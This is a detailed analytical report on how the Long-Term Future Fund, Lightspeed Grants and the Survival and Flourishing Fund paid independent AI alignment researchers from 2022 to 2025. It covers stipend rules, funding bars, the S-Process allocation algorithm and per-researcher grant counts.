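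The argument about outside pay is strongest for people with a track record. Seventy percent of $400,000 is $280,000, more than the fund paid any independent researcher in the period, so on these figures even Turner's stipend was modest. The argument is weaker for people in their first year of alignment work, who could not yet get such a job and might otherwise do a doctorate or take a junior engineering post. Their stipends under the 70% rule depend heavily on which alternative the manager has in mind. University pay is a natural comparison for much of this research and is usually lower, but Parikh's procedure doesn't use it.

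He also says that the fund's grants are probably lower than what established AI safety organisations pay. He presents this as an impression and gives no salaries, though the median rate in the table is compatible with it.

### After the collapse of FTX

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders had become major donors to effective altruist causes, collapsed in November 2022. The LTFF had not depended on FTX as some projects had, but Bergal writes that the collapse brought it more applications and made each decision harder and more consequential, because the field as a whole had less money. At least one fund manager was overwhelmed with work on the aftermath.

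The fund responded by raising its funding bar, the average score an application had to exceed to be approved. The manager in charge of an application scored it from −5 to +5, and other managers could add their own scores. According to the Long-Term Future Fund, the bar rose from 2.0 to 2.5 in November 2022 and rose again in July 2023. Bergal and colleagues estimate that, if the scores were consistent over time, the 2.5 bar would have ruled out 28% of the grants the fund had made earlier in 2022.

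Zhang's typical borderline applicant is a student about to finish a degree at a well-known university, or a recent graduate, who asks for 6 to 12 months of funding to work on a project. A fairly prominent researcher may be mentoring the applicant and may like the project, but the fund's managers don't find it compelling. The applicant is above average but hasn't yet done anything exceptional. Zhang thought the median application of this kind would have been just above the old bar and a bit below the new one. Another of the fictional grants that would have passed only the old bar is $85,000 for a computer science PhD to move into agent foundations, the mathematical theory of agents, after an earlier upskilling grant that produced little.

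The table doesn't show the fall in independent researchers that one would therefore expect after October 2022. The fund approved 38 narrow-count grants in the ten months to October, or 3.8 a month, and 28 in the six months from November to April, or 4.7 a month. Across all causes, the table lists about 16 grants a month in both periods, though December 2022 had only three and March 2023 had 29, the most of any month. More people were applying, and Zhang and Parikh say the applications had also improved, so as many as before could still pass a higher bar.

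Among narrow-count grants with a stated term, the median monthly rate fell from about $7,100 for the 20 that the fund approved up to October 2022 to about $4,700 for the 23 that it approved afterwards. The typical term stayed at about six months. These groups are small, and some of the November decisions may have come before the collapse, so the difference could be partly chance. The later applicants may also have included more people in cheaper countries or earlier in their careers. No manager announced a cut in pay, but a fund that weighs how much good a grant does against its cost will tend to drop expensive grants first when money is short, even if it doesn't change its pay rule.

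The managers had doubts about the rule. Habryka wrote in the report that he had been rethinking stipends since the collapse. Many good projects could no longer afford what they had paid before, and he thought it might be right to cut stipends a lot, lose some talented people and be better able to survive the next shock. But he was very unsure. Public concern about AI had begun to rise, and he could imagine it bringing in new money. It might also bring in new researchers, whose competition would lower pay, which he said would also be great.

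Zhang had similar second thoughts about a grant outside alignment. In February 2022 the fund had paid $200,000 for three people to spend four months building the forecasting site Manifold Markets. In June 2023 he was still broadly glad of the grant, but he noted that spending $200,000 had arguably become much more costly since he recommended it.

### Wentworth and Turner

The two highest-paid independent researchers in the table, Wentworth and Turner, were both renewals. Both had started on $30,000 grants a few years earlier.

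Wentworth left a job as a data scientist in late 2018, tried several things and got his first grant about a year later. In his 2021 guide, he expected to make about $90,000 that year. He wrote that each application took him about a day and that a decision usually came within a month or so. He also reported Habryka's rough view of what gets an alignment researcher funded: an application that clearly shows an understanding of the problem, a reference from someone the managers trust, or public writing that shows the same understanding. Wentworth thought new people would usually have to rely on the writing, though he had all three by the time of his own renewals.

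After the six privately funded months that began with the December 2021 grant, the LTFF approved $180,000 in September 2022 for a year of research on applications of natural abstraction. The monthly rate of $15,000 was 80% higher than the previous grant's, and the total was about twice his 2021 income. No reason for the increase is public. Under the 70% rule, $180,000 corresponds to an industry salary of about $257,000, which is plausible for an experienced data scientist or machine learning researcher in an expensive city. But the fund had supported him for much less two years earlier, so either it had changed its view of what he could earn, or it had begun to pay for his record, or he had started to ask for more. The timing may also have helped, since the fund raised its bar two months later.

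Turner's grants grew about sevenfold between 2020 and 2023, mostly because they went from supplementing his income to providing all of it. The Long-Term Future Fund's *September 2020* (2020) lists $30,000 for him to study when and why AI designs would seek power over their environment. He received another $30,000 in 2021 to formalise how an AI system can avoid side effects. He was a doctoral student when he received both grants. The $31,500 in 2022 topped up a fellowship. All three sums supplemented money from an institution, while the $220,000 in 2023 was his whole stipend for a year.

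The work in 2023 was on shard theory, the idea that training gives an agent many separate values that are active in different situations, and on interpretability in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from rewards. The fund also gave $115,411 to a team that Turner led for work on steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adding a chosen pattern to its internal activity while it runs. That grant covered pay for five people, travel and office space.

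Habryka counted the grants to Turner among the best the LTFF had made in recent years, though he had little enthusiasm for the research directions. He argued that it is more important to reward work that shows the evaluator was at least partly wrong about a direction than work whose value the evaluator already took for granted. This is an unusual argument for a grantmaker, and it protects researchers who disagree with the person judging them, which matters in a field where experts often disagree. It also depends on the evaluator noticing that he was wrong. Habryka had followed Turner's public writing for years, and a stranger with an equally unfashionable idea would have had a harder time persuading him.

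Habryka also criticized the very formal, academic presentation of Turner's theorems on power-seeking. He deeply regretted it because he thought it had led people to read too much into the theorems, and he said Turner seemed to regret it too.

He expected the size of the stipend to have wide effects, presumably because other researchers and funders would treat it as a reference point. At the median rate in the table, $220,000 would have paid for about 41 months of one researcher's time. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Alexander Turner*, a later page by the same grantmaking team, acknowledges that the stipend was "on the higher side" but cites Turner's earning potential in the private sector and the quality of his earlier research as justification. It dates the award to January 2023, whereas the LTFF's table has April, and lists one paper as a result of the grant so far.

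His profile on the website of the mentoring programme MATS, *Alex Turner*, lists him as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, which makes the claim about his earning potential easier to believe. The profile doesn't give his start date, and neither fund's entry records whether he spent the full twelve months on the grant.

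## Lightspeed Grants in 2023 and the rounds of the Survival and Flourishing Fund

In June 2023, two months after the last LTFF grants in that count, Lightspeed Grants opened for applications. It had a budget of $5 million and accepted requests for $5,000 to $5 million. Applicants had 30 days to apply, and Habryka, who had evaluated grants for both the LTFF and SFF, thought the form should take an hour or two. He promised decisions within 60 days, or within 14 days for applicants who chose a faster route. On that route, a single evaluator could fund them before the round ended, and more than 200 applicants chose it. The main decisions went out in August, roughly on time, though one applicant was still waiting months later because the email had bounced.

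Lightspeed was unusually easy for individuals to use. Applicants who needed a fiscal sponsor could receive the money through Hack Club Bank. On its application form, Lightspeed told people who would live mainly on the grant to ask for their full payroll cost, including self-employment taxes. Lightspeed's grant amounts should therefore include some costs that the LTFF's 70% rule left out.

Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants, nearly twice its launch budget. The grants are listed only in a column of SFF's table for the second half of 2023. When someone asked where to find a list, the organisers replied that they should have published their own, but doing so had seemed less urgent once SFF's table included the grants.

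### How the S-Process sets an amount

Both funds used the S-Process, in which the "S" stands for "simulation". *SFF’s “S-process” for making grant recommendations* credits it to Tallinn, Habryka and the AI researcher Andrew Critch. Evaluators state how much good each additional dollar would do, and software works out the grant amounts. A manager at the LTFF, by contrast, compared a request with what the applicant could earn elsewhere.

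SFF usually picks six recommenders for a round. Each gives every application a marginal value function, a curve showing how valuable the first dollar would be and how quickly further dollars become less valuable. The funder decides how much to defer to each recommender. Software then has the recommenders take turns giving money to whatever they value most at that point.

In this invented example, researchers P, Q and R each ask for $30,000. The funder has $60,000 and lets two recommenders, Ada and Ben, direct $40,000 and $20,000 of it respectively. The numbers are the points each recommender gives to successive blocks of $10,000.

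| Recommender and applicant | First $10,000 | Second $10,000 | Third $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada on P | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Ada on Q | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Ada on R | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben on P | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| Ben on Q | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben on R | 7 | 5 | 2 |

Ada first gives $10,000 to P. Ben also likes P best, but P already has its first $10,000. He values P's second $10,000 at 6 points and R's first at 7, so he gives $10,000 to R. Ada then funds P's second $10,000 and Ben funds R's second, which uses up his money. Ada spends her last $20,000 on Q's first $10,000 and P's third. P ends up with $30,000, R with $20,000 and Q with $10,000.

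R does well even though Ada thinks it is worthless. This is deliberate, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund explains that the system generally favours projects that excite at least one recommender, rather than those that excite all of them. If the funder trusted Ben more and swapped the two budgets, P would get $20,000 and R $30,000.

In a real round, the recommenders look at these results, vote on which applications to discuss, change their numbers and run the software again. The funder can adjust the final amounts and make grants that the process didn't recommend.

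Lightspeed described a somewhat different algorithm when it launched. Each evaluator first spends their whole budget as if nobody else were giving. When several evaluators have paid for the same dollar of a grant, they split the cost and spend the money they get back on their next choice. This repeats until almost nothing comes back. With the numbers above, Ada and Ben would share the cost of P's first $20,000, and Ada would have enough left to pay for Q's second block. P would get $30,000 and Q $20,000. R would get $10,000, half of what it got under the other algorithm with the same evaluations.

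Amounts from the S-Process are therefore a weaker guide to pay than the LTFF's. For example, Lightspeed recommended $1,000 for one interpretability project, although the smallest request it accepted was $5,000. The researcher must have received only part of what they asked for.

### Speculation grants

An SFF round takes six to eight months, about as long as a typical LTFF grant was meant to last. One person can approve a speculation grant before the round ends. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF’s Speculation Grants Program*, last updated in February 2025, about 40 people called Speculators had a combined budget of around $20 million, up from an initial $4 million. Tallinn supplied all of it. Lightspeed's faster route in 2023 used the same program.

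A speculation grant is an advance on whatever the round later recommends, so the researcher receives the larger of the two amounts in total. If a researcher gets $50,000 early and the round recommends $80,000, they receive another $30,000. If the round recommends only $20,000, they keep the $50,000 but receive nothing more.

The round also affects how much a Speculator can give away next. In the program's example, Alice spends $50,000 of her $200,000 budget on a grant. By the recommenders' valuations, this grant was worth $33,000 of the best dollars in the round. Tallinn has chosen to give back three dollars for each of those, so Alice's remaining $150,000 grows by $99,000 to $249,000. If Alice is also a recommender, the software leaves her valuations out of this calculation.

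Speculators who want larger budgets therefore have a reason to fund work they expect the next group of recommenders to like. They can still fund an unfashionable researcher, but they will have less to give next time if the recommenders disagree.

### How to read the double amounts

In the Lightspeed column, the main figures already include the first tranches, or instalments, shown in brackets. The main figures in the column's 95 rows add up to $9,623,415, which matches the announced $9.62 million. The first tranches total about $5.67 million and the second about $3.95 million. The first total is close to the $5 million launch budget, so the second tranches may well have come from money that became available later, though SFF doesn't explain the split.

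In SFF's own columns, the brackets show speculation grants. A few of these replaced both SFF's recommendation and Lightspeed's second tranche. Orthogonal, an alignment research organisation, is listed with $493,000 from Lightspeed, with $438,000 in brackets, and $0 from SFF, with $275,000 in brackets. Its total is the sum of the two bracketed amounts, $713,000, while adding all the figures in the row gives $1,206,000.

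The two rounds ran at the same time with different evaluators. Lightspeed settled its amounts first, and SFF's recommenders took them into account to avoid accidentally funding the same work twice. Of the $21.29 million that SFF announced, $9.16 million came from its own recommendations. Another $2.51 million had already gone out above the recommended amounts, including part of a grant that Tallinn made on his own to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

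### How many alignment researchers Lightspeed funded

Of the 95 Lightspeed rows, 21 contain both a surname and a technical alignment topic. They total $1,829,800, or 19% of what Lightspeed recommended. The table lists them with the amounts that the Survival and Flourishing Fund reports, and the sums and medians below are calculated from those amounts.

| Row in SFF's table | Total | Of which first tranche |
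|---|---|---|
| Hebbar Cognition Theory | $269,200 | $203,200 |
| Payor Alignment Research | $266,000 | $210,000 |
| Wang AI Safety Research | $244,500 | $233,500 |
| Carey AI Safety Research | $191,000 | $0 |
| Jha Agent Foundations Research | $100,400 | $85,400 |
| Nabeshima Interpretability Study | $88,900 | $69,900 |
| Thibodeau Alignment Research | $88,000 | $71,000 |
| Dupuis Cyborg Cognition | $87,000 | $0 |
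| Levoso Algorithm Interpretability | $86,000 | $0 |
| Shai Interpretability Research | $75,500 | $57,500 |
| Farnik Interpretability | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Bloom's Trajectory Models Study | $52,000 | $0 |
| Carroll Developmental Interpretability | $50,900 | $31,900 |
| Jose Interpretability Research | $50,300 | $47,300 |
| Bhatt AI Safety Research | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| Fox Agency Research | $32,500 | $31,500 |
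| Khan AI Debate Oversight | $20,000 | $0 |
| Pope Alignment Research | $10,800 | $9,800 |
| Krachun AI Safety Research | $9,900 | $8,900 |
| Howe RL Safety Research | $5,900 | $4,900 |
| Hiremath Interpretability Tools | $1,000 | $0 |

The median grant is $60,000, nearly twice the $32,000 median of the LTFF's narrow-count grants with a stated term in the previous period. The total is more than double the $0.78 million the LTFF gave to the same kind of researcher in the first four months of 2023. A count based only on the LTFF would therefore leave out a large part of the money for that year.

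It is much less clear that Lightspeed paid individuals better. The rows don't list grant durations, so monthly rates can't be calculated, and they don't show whether the named person worked alone. The four largest rows account for 53% of the money. Three of them exceed the $220,000 that the LTFF recommended for Turner, its highest stipend for an independent researcher in the period. Some may well have covered a small team or more than a year. Some of the people may also have had an employer. The 21 rows are best treated as an upper limit on the narrow count, apart from the doubtful cases below.

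The $1.83 million would pay for about 22 researcher-years at the LTFF's average cost of $82,000 each, or about 29 at its median rate. Both figures are guesses that assume Lightspeed's grantees cost about as much as the LTFF's. The instruction to include payroll taxes is one reason to think they cost more.

Several other rows are doubtful:

- "Raffel Alignment Methods Review" ($111,000) could be research or a survey of other people's work.
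- "Haddad Automating Experts" ($186,700), "Monson Energy Surface Extraction" ($62,800) and "Jones Cybersecurity for AI" ($32,500) name a person, but their connection to alignment is uncertain.
- "Shard Theory Model Internals" ($116,500), "LLM Safety Research" ($44,000) and "Freestyle Research" ($96,000) don't name anyone.

Including the four named rows would raise the count to 25 and the total to $2.22 million, while the median would hardly change, to $62,800. Including all seven would raise the count to 28 and the total to $2.48 million. The narrow count excludes "Hu Alignment Upskilling" ($10,600), which belongs in the broad count, and "Greene Lab Cognitive Oversight" ($13,800), because a lab is an institution.

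### Researchers on both funds' lists

Four of the 21 rows very probably refer to people the LTFF had also funded. One is Dupuis. Lightspeed lists Bloom, who had $50,000 from the LTFF for interpretability, at $52,000. Liam Carroll had a six-week LTFF grant to write about singular learning theory. Lightspeed's $50,900 grant was for developmental interpretability, which uses that theory to study how a model's structure forms during training. Arun Jose's LTFF grant covered both study and research, and Lightspeed's $50,300 grant was for interpretability research.

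These four rows add up to $240,200, about 13% of the Lightspeed tally. Adding the two funds' narrow counts would count three people twice. Using the broad count, which includes Jose's LTFF grant, would make it four.

Jha is a weaker match. The LTFF gave Tushant Jha $40,000 in 2020, partly for alignment, but the surname is common and the grants are three years apart. Thibodeau does not count as an overlap because none of the LTFF grants described so far are under that name.

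Lightspeed lists $116,500 for "Shard Theory Model Internals" without a surname. The grant may have gone to Turner's team, since he was a main developer of shard theory. The LTFF had given the team he led $115,411 for work on steering vectors. The two amounts are so close that the team may have sent the same budget to both funds and taken only one grant, in which case one fund's records overstate what it paid. The amounts could equally be payments for two successive periods.

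Lightspeed's evaluators don't seem to have had a simple rule for people who already had a grant. Bloom and Dupuis got nothing in the first tranche and their full amounts in the second, which would fit a rule that put people without funding first. But Jose and Carroll got most of their money in the first tranche.

### How far SFF itself funds individuals

SFF had always worked mainly with charities. *Survival and Flourishing Fund grant applications open* (2019) said that the new fund could pay only charities, and that anyone else would have to start a charity or find one to sponsor them. A reminder, *Survival and Flourishing Fund applications closing in 3 days*, added that people affiliated with a university could also receive grants. Both counts here would usually exclude those people, because a university hosts their work.

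When the next round opened, *Survival and Flourishing grant applications open until March* mentioned the organisers' early plans for a separate round of grants to individuals and projects, but nothing concrete. A sister body, Survival and Flourishing Projects, made the smaller grants to individuals, according to the EA Forum's *Survival and Flourishing*. The estimates here omit its grants, so the totals for those years may be somewhat low.

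SFF's own rounds still require independent researchers to have an agreement with a fiscal sponsor before they apply. Small organisations can use the same arrangement. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists $70,000 for AI Impacts, a research group, with MIRI as the charity that would receive it. Recommenders in that first round could veto their group's endorsement of a grant, and the list omits any grant made despite a veto.

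In the table for late 2023, no row with money from SFF's own round names an independent researcher. Some projects in the table may have been one person's work, but this isn't clear from their names. The tables for 2020 to 2022 and for 2024 were not counted row by row for this report, so those recommendations could include individuals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) names three individual researchers, Wentworth, David Lorell and James Payor, each for "general support" of research that he leads.

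| Researcher | Charity that receives the money | Recommended in the round | Speculation grant | Total meant to be granted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Wentworth | Lightcone Infrastructure | $258,000 | $200,000 | $258,000 |
| David Lorell | Lightcone Infrastructure | $230,000 | $130,000 | $230,000 |
| James Payor | Good Forever Foundation | $202,000 | $210,000 | $210,000 |

Together they were due $698,000, about 2% of the $34.92 million that SFF expected to distribute. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025) counts 89 recommended organisations, so these three are about 3% of the recipients.

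Wentworth's $258,000, for example, came from three parts of the S-Process. Recommenders in the main track gave him $108,000, those in a track meant to support AI that strengthens human freedom gave him $120,000, and a simulated recommender that averages everyone's valuations gave him $30,000. If the total was meant to last a year, it comes to $21,500 a month, compared with $15,000 a month from his LTFF grant in 2022. But the table lists no term, and because the money is for "research led by" Wentworth, it might also pay other people.

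The second-largest grant in Lightspeed's list was probably for Payor. If so, the two funds recommended $468,000 for his research in about two years.

Speculation grants to these three researchers add up to $540,000, or 77% of the total they were due, compared with about 22% for the round as a whole. In effect, individual Speculators had settled most of the amount before the recommenders finished. None of the three had to raise outside money, unlike the many organisations that received part of their recommendation as a matching pledge, which pays out only if other donors give.

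Other grants in the 2025 table could also fund one person's work. The Eisenstat Research Program, whose title includes a surname, is listed at $593,000, split equally between MIRI and another charity. AI Lab Watch, which Lightcone Infrastructure hosts, is listed at $371,000. SFF doesn't state how many people either amount would pay. Including the Eisenstat program would bring the share for named researchers to 3.7% of the round.

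Applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) is slow and uncertain for someone who needs the money for living expenses. SFF guarantees an applicant consideration in a round only after a Speculator has approved a grant to them, and it reports that more than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had such a grant. SFF says a charity usually gets its money within about 20 business days of approval, but checks can add one to three months. Unsuccessful applicants get no feedback. SFF generally doesn't track what grantees do afterwards, so it probably couldn't supply the missing grant terms from its own records.

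For 2026, SFF plans to distribute between $20 million and $40 million. It expected to announce recommendations from the main round in September and from three themed rounds (climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement) by the end of November. The counts here exclude these recommendations. Alignment researchers are more likely to appear in the main round than in the themed rounds.

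## May 2023 to 2025: fewer grants from the Long-Term Future Fund

After April 2023 the LTFF turned down most applicants. *May 2023 to March 2024* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024) reports that the fund accepted 159 of 825 applications in those 11 months and paid out 141 grants worth $5,363,105. The monthly figures and means in the table are calculated from the two payout reports.

| | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to March 2024 |
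|---|---|---|
| Months | 16 | 11 |
| Grants paid out | 327 | 141 |
| Grants a month | 20.4 | 12.8 |
| Total paid out | $12.16 million | $5.36 million |
| Paid out a month | $760,000 | $488,000 |
| Mean grant | $37,200 | $38,000 |
| Applications accepted | 37.4% | 19.3% |
| Applications accepted, excluding desk rejections | 50.0% | 23.7% |

The fund made fewer grants, but they were about as large as before. Its managers fully evaluated about 61 applications a month, up from about 41, and rejected about 47 of them, up from about 20.

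### One-person alignment grants held steady

The fall doesn't show up among independent alignment researchers. The report's table of grants has 122 rows, 11 of them dated April 2024, after the period ends. The official total of 141 seems to include those 11, because it equals the 122 rows plus six grants that appear only in the long write-ups and 13 that the recipients kept out of the record. The comparison below therefore includes the April rows and treats the period as 12 months.

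| Narrow count | January 2022 to April 2023 | May 2023 to April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | 66 | 53 |
| Grants a month | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| Total amount | $2.84 million | $2.06 million |
| Share of all money recommended | 22% | 33% |
| Grants with a stated term | 43 | 43 |
| Median amount of those | $32,000 | $40,000 |
| Median term | 6 months | 6 months |
| Median monthly rate | about $5,300 | about $6,700 |
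| Researcher-years in those grants | 27.6 | 19.7 |
| Cost per researcher-year | about $82,000 | about $89,000 |

The 53 grants went to at most 49 people, because Bilal Chughtai, Thomas Kwa, Sviatoslav Chalnev and Aidan Ewart each appear twice. The median of all 53 amounts, including the ten without a term, is about $36,000.

Researcher time fell a little. The ten grants without a term total $304,722, which would pay for three to six more researcher-years at $4,000 to $8,000 a month, bringing the total to between 23 and 26 researcher-years in twelve months. The earlier period, scaled to twelve months, had between 25 and 30. Terms also became shorter. Only five of the 43 grants with a term lasted a year, compared with ten before, and ten lasted four months. Sixteen of the 53 grant summaries mention MATS (formerly SERI MATS), mostly because the researcher wanted to continue a project begun there.

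The median monthly rate rose by about a quarter, but most returning researchers didn't get a raise. Nicky Pochinkov went from $8,333 a month to $5,975, Garrett Baker from $8,000 to $5,833 and Samuel Brown from $7,846 to $6,858. Logan Smith stayed at $6,667. Only Wentworth's rate rose, from $15,000 to $16,667, with a $200,000 grant in January 2024. The higher median therefore probably reflects who the new grantees were, and perhaps how much computing time they needed, more than any decision to pay better. Only the summary of Yuxiao Li's $45,000 grant separates the stipend ($35,000) from compute ($10,000).

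The classification involves some judgment again:

- Six summaries, including Nathaniel Monson's ($70,000) and Philip Quirke's ($61,000), combine study with a named research topic. They count as research under the usual rule. Moving them to upskilling would leave 47 grants, or 3.9 a month.
- Two grants went to organisations but paid for one named person's research, Jay Bailey's through AI Safety Support and Quentin Feuillade-Montixi's through Prompt Human. The count includes both.
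- An anonymous grant of $275,000 for an interpretability platform is out because it also paid contractors. It would have been the largest on the list.
- Shoshannah Tekofsky's $90,000 is out because her experiments were about collective human intelligence. Zachary Furman's $40,000 is out because he worked in a research group at the University of Melbourne.

The table lists the $98,000 for Palisade Research under July 2023, but the previous payout report had already described that grant, so adding the two reports together may count it twice. Jacques Thibodeau received $27,108 from the LTFF in October 2023, so he is very probably another researcher funded by both the LTFF and Lightspeed. Monson may be one too, since Lightspeed's list includes a "Monson Energy Surface Extraction".

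### Why the fund had to be stricter

Zhang and colleagues attribute the higher funding bar to the shortage of money across the field after the collapse of FTX, which they don't name, and to the LTFF's own shortage of cash. They say the LTFF's shortage raised the bar several more times until it peaked around September 2023.

In August 2023, Zhang and Parikh wrote that the fund would have roughly $1 million in reserves and firm pledges for the next six months, a fifth or a sixth of what it had been spending. They wanted to raise $5 million. The fund was also trying to become less dependent on Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 40% of its money over the years. As a stopgap, Open Philanthropy was adding $2 to every $1 that other donors gave, in place of direct grants, which made the fund's income depend on small donors while it was short of money.

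A fund with savings could have absorbed some of this. The LTFF generally evened out its spending over months but not over years, so in a bad year for donations it raised its bar for grants almost at once. Zhang and Parikh defended the policy by saying that the managers weren't experts on when to spend, that donors could invest unused money better than the fund could, and that donors had complained about slow spending in the past.

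The fund also delayed decisions. Bergal and colleagues had put about the bottom 40% of the grants above the bar on hold until it was clearer how much money would come in, and some applicants didn't know. In the comments under the fund's *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* (2023), one person who had applied at the end of April wrote that they had emailed twice in four months without an answer. The fund apologised for the delay and the missed emails. A four-month wait is hard for someone applying for six months of living costs.

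Donors gave enough to use up all the matching funds, and by spring 2024 the fund's bar for grants was back to about its early 2023 level. Spending still seems to have stayed well below the target. The public grants dated September 2023 to February 2024 total $1.76 million, and adding every undated and unpublished grant in the report would bring that to only $2.6 million.

The dates of the narrow-count grants fit this account. The fund made nine from July to September 2023, when the bar was highest, and another nine in October alone. It averaged about five a month from October to April.

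The managers also decided to judge applications more strictly in one field, mechanistic interpretability, the branch of interpretability that tries to work out the exact computations inside a model. Other funders and employers had become interested in the field, partly thanks to work by LTFF grantees, and the managers hoped to encourage other kinds of safety research. Zhang and colleagues call the change mild or moderate. The grants fit that description, with interpretability the subject of 15 of the 31 narrow-count grants from May to December 2023 and 8 of the 22 from January to April 2024, but with numbers this small, the drop could easily be chance.

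### Which stipends went first

Upskilling grants accounted for some of the fall of more than a third in the total. The table lists eight grants for people learning alignment skills outside a university, worth $97,515 together, compared with 36 worth $932,246 in the previous period. Even if the six mixed grants above counted as upskilling, the number per month would have fallen by almost half.

The fund still paid for formal study. One anonymous grantee got $115,000 towards a master's degree at New York University, more than the eight upskilling grants combined. The managers explained why they gave Gabriel Mukobi $40,680 towards a master's at Stanford. They compared him with the MATS graduates who had only just been good enough to fund, and thought he was better than the typical graduate at finding his own direction. They also thought a master's student faces fewer personal risks than an independent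 researcher, because a university offers more company and mental health support. But he might get less mentoring in alignment than someone extending a MATS project.

The fund's posts for donors describe in more detail the kinds of grants that a higher bar excludes. For the first post, Parikh ranked six months of applications by score and worked out how far down the list each possible budget would reach. He and Zhang then randomly chose applications from each group and based their fictional grants on them. The table shows some of the stipends in Zhang and Parikh, with monthly rates added.

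| Six-month budget needed | Fictional stipend | Monthly rate |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $55,000 for a year: theoretical computer science PhD in a cheap area, studying how advanced models fail | $4,583 |
| $1 million | $120,000 for a year: machine learning PhD with a new approach to interpretability | $10,000 |
| $1 million | $7,500 for four months: physics PhD student moving into AI safety | $1,875 |
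| $5 million (bar of 2.5) | $75,000 for nine months: recent master's graduate working on safety evaluations with a senior researcher | $8,333 |
| $7.5 million (bar of 2.0) | $85,000 for a year: computer science PhD moving into agent foundations after an upskilling grant with little to show for it | $7,083 |
| $10 million (lower than any past bar) | $40,000 for six months: junior software engineer continuing alignment research at a well-known institution | $6,667 |

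In August 2023 the bar was 2.9, between the $1 million and $5 million levels. The agent foundations researcher would therefore have been the first to miss out on funding, when the bar rose in November 2022. The recent graduate would have been at risk in July 2023, despite having a senior collaborator. Price doesn't seem to determine the order, since the second most secure kind of stipend in the table is also the most expensive. A track record and a strong recommendation seem to matter more. The examples are only rough guides, because managers scored applications carefully only when they were near the bar, and the examples leave out most of what the managers would have known about the applicant.

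A higher bar can also put people off applying. One commenter, a software developer, wrote that the post had moved them towards thinking "it's a bad idea to fund me". Zhang and Parikh had asked applicants not to tailor their proposals to the post.

By November the example grants were smaller and more unusual. Zhang's *Hypothetical grants that the Long-Term Future Fund narrowly rejected* (2023) describes a request for about $25,000 to continue work on a language model that plays chess. The applicant wanted to make it play less aggressively, as a small test of whether such models can be made to follow high-level priorities. The post lists some of the most promising proposals the fund had recently turned down, but by the following spring Zhang was telling donors to read them as grants the fund would now narrowly accept. A third post, the Long-Term Future Fund's *The grant decision boundary*,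 mixes narrow acceptances with narrow rejections. Its first example is again a six-month stipend to continue independent AI safety research, so such applicants were evidently still close to the fund's cutoff.

### Logan Smith's renewals

Smith depended on the fund while its bar for grants kept changing. According to Zhang and colleagues, the fund had supported him for two years with $40,000 every six months, or four grants totaling $160,000. This came to $6,667 a month. Under the 70% rule, his $80,000 a year corresponds to an industry salary of about $114,000.

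The public tables show only three of the four grants, in January 2022, September 2022 and October 2023. The missing one probably dates from spring 2023 and may be among the public grants that the earlier report left out of its table. It could also be the one Zhang wrote up at length, because his heading describes tools that use language models to help alignment researchers, while the October row is for sparse autoencoders. The narrow count must include the write-up and the October row as a single grant, because otherwise the total would not be 141.

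Smith had to apply four times for six-month grants, whereas a two-year grant would have required one application. The bar for funding also changed over that time. It was 2.0 for both grants in 2022, 2.5 in spring 2023 if the missing grant dates from then, and close to its peak in October 2023. He may also have gone unpaid for some weeks. If the January 2022 grant started when the fund approved it, it ran out in July, about two months before the next approval. One commenter on the August 2023 post asked how people who live on grants avoid such gaps, and whether they ask for enough money. The payout reports don't include this information.

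Short terms limited how much the fund could lose on a project that wasn't working. Smith's project succeeded in finding directions in language models that people can interpret. He and his collaborators used sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to break a model's internal activity into simpler parts. Hoagy Cunningham, their paper's first author, also had LTFF grants. Anthropic later published very similar research, and Zhang believes that it then hired some of the independent researchers the fund had paid to work on sparse autoencoders. His impression was that this line of work, inside and outside Anthropic, was among the most meaningful progress in AI safety in 2023.

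A senior figure in the field, who according to Zhang didn't work at Anthropic, strongly disagreed with this description before publication. This person thought Anthropic's paper was much more valuable because it gave other researchers enough evidence to build on, while the independent paper didn't settle the matter. Zhang found the argument plausible but not overwhelming, and said he lacked the expertise to judge. What the $160,000 bought depends on how much the field would have learned from Anthropic alone.

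### April 2024 to the end of 2025

The detailed record stops in April 2024. The LTFF doesn't seem to have published another payout report, and a later one looks unlikely now that the fund has closed (EA Funds, *The Long-Term Future Fund has closed*).

| Period | One-person alignment grants | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 47 | $2.06 million |
| 2023 | 50 | $1.94 million |
| January to April 2024 | 22 | $0.90 million |
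| May to December 2024 | no figure | no figure |
| 2025 | no figure | no figure |

The public database of EA Funds should fill some of this gap, but its headline figure of 1,591 grants is a total for four funds from 2017 to 2025. Copies of the database are incomplete. Longterm Wiki, for example, lists 544 of the more than 820 grants the LTFF made. The sources also differ on grants before the gap. Longterm Wiki's entry *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension* lists about $52,000 for Aengus Lynch in January 2024, or roughly $8,700 a month, but the payout report's table has no row for this grant.

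EA Funds stopped processing new grant recommendations from 1 June to 31 July 2025 while it left its fiscal sponsor, Effective Ventures, and merged with the Centre for Effective Altruism. The pause covered all of EA Funds, so the LTFF presumably approved no new grants in those two months. The only detailed accounts come from a sister fund, the Animal Welfare Fund. According to its report for April to June 2025, its managers approved nothing new after 1 June but went on rejecting applications. It began evaluating again in August and then returned to full volume. If the LTFF followed the same schedule, an alignment researcher whose six-month stipend ended in June would have had to wait at least until August for a renewal.

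One outside estimate puts the LTFF's giving in 2025 at about $3 million. Its author considers it uncertain because earlier payouts had been higher and the fund hadn't published a payout report for a long time. That would be about $250,000 a month, roughly half the fund's rate in the 11 months to March 2024.

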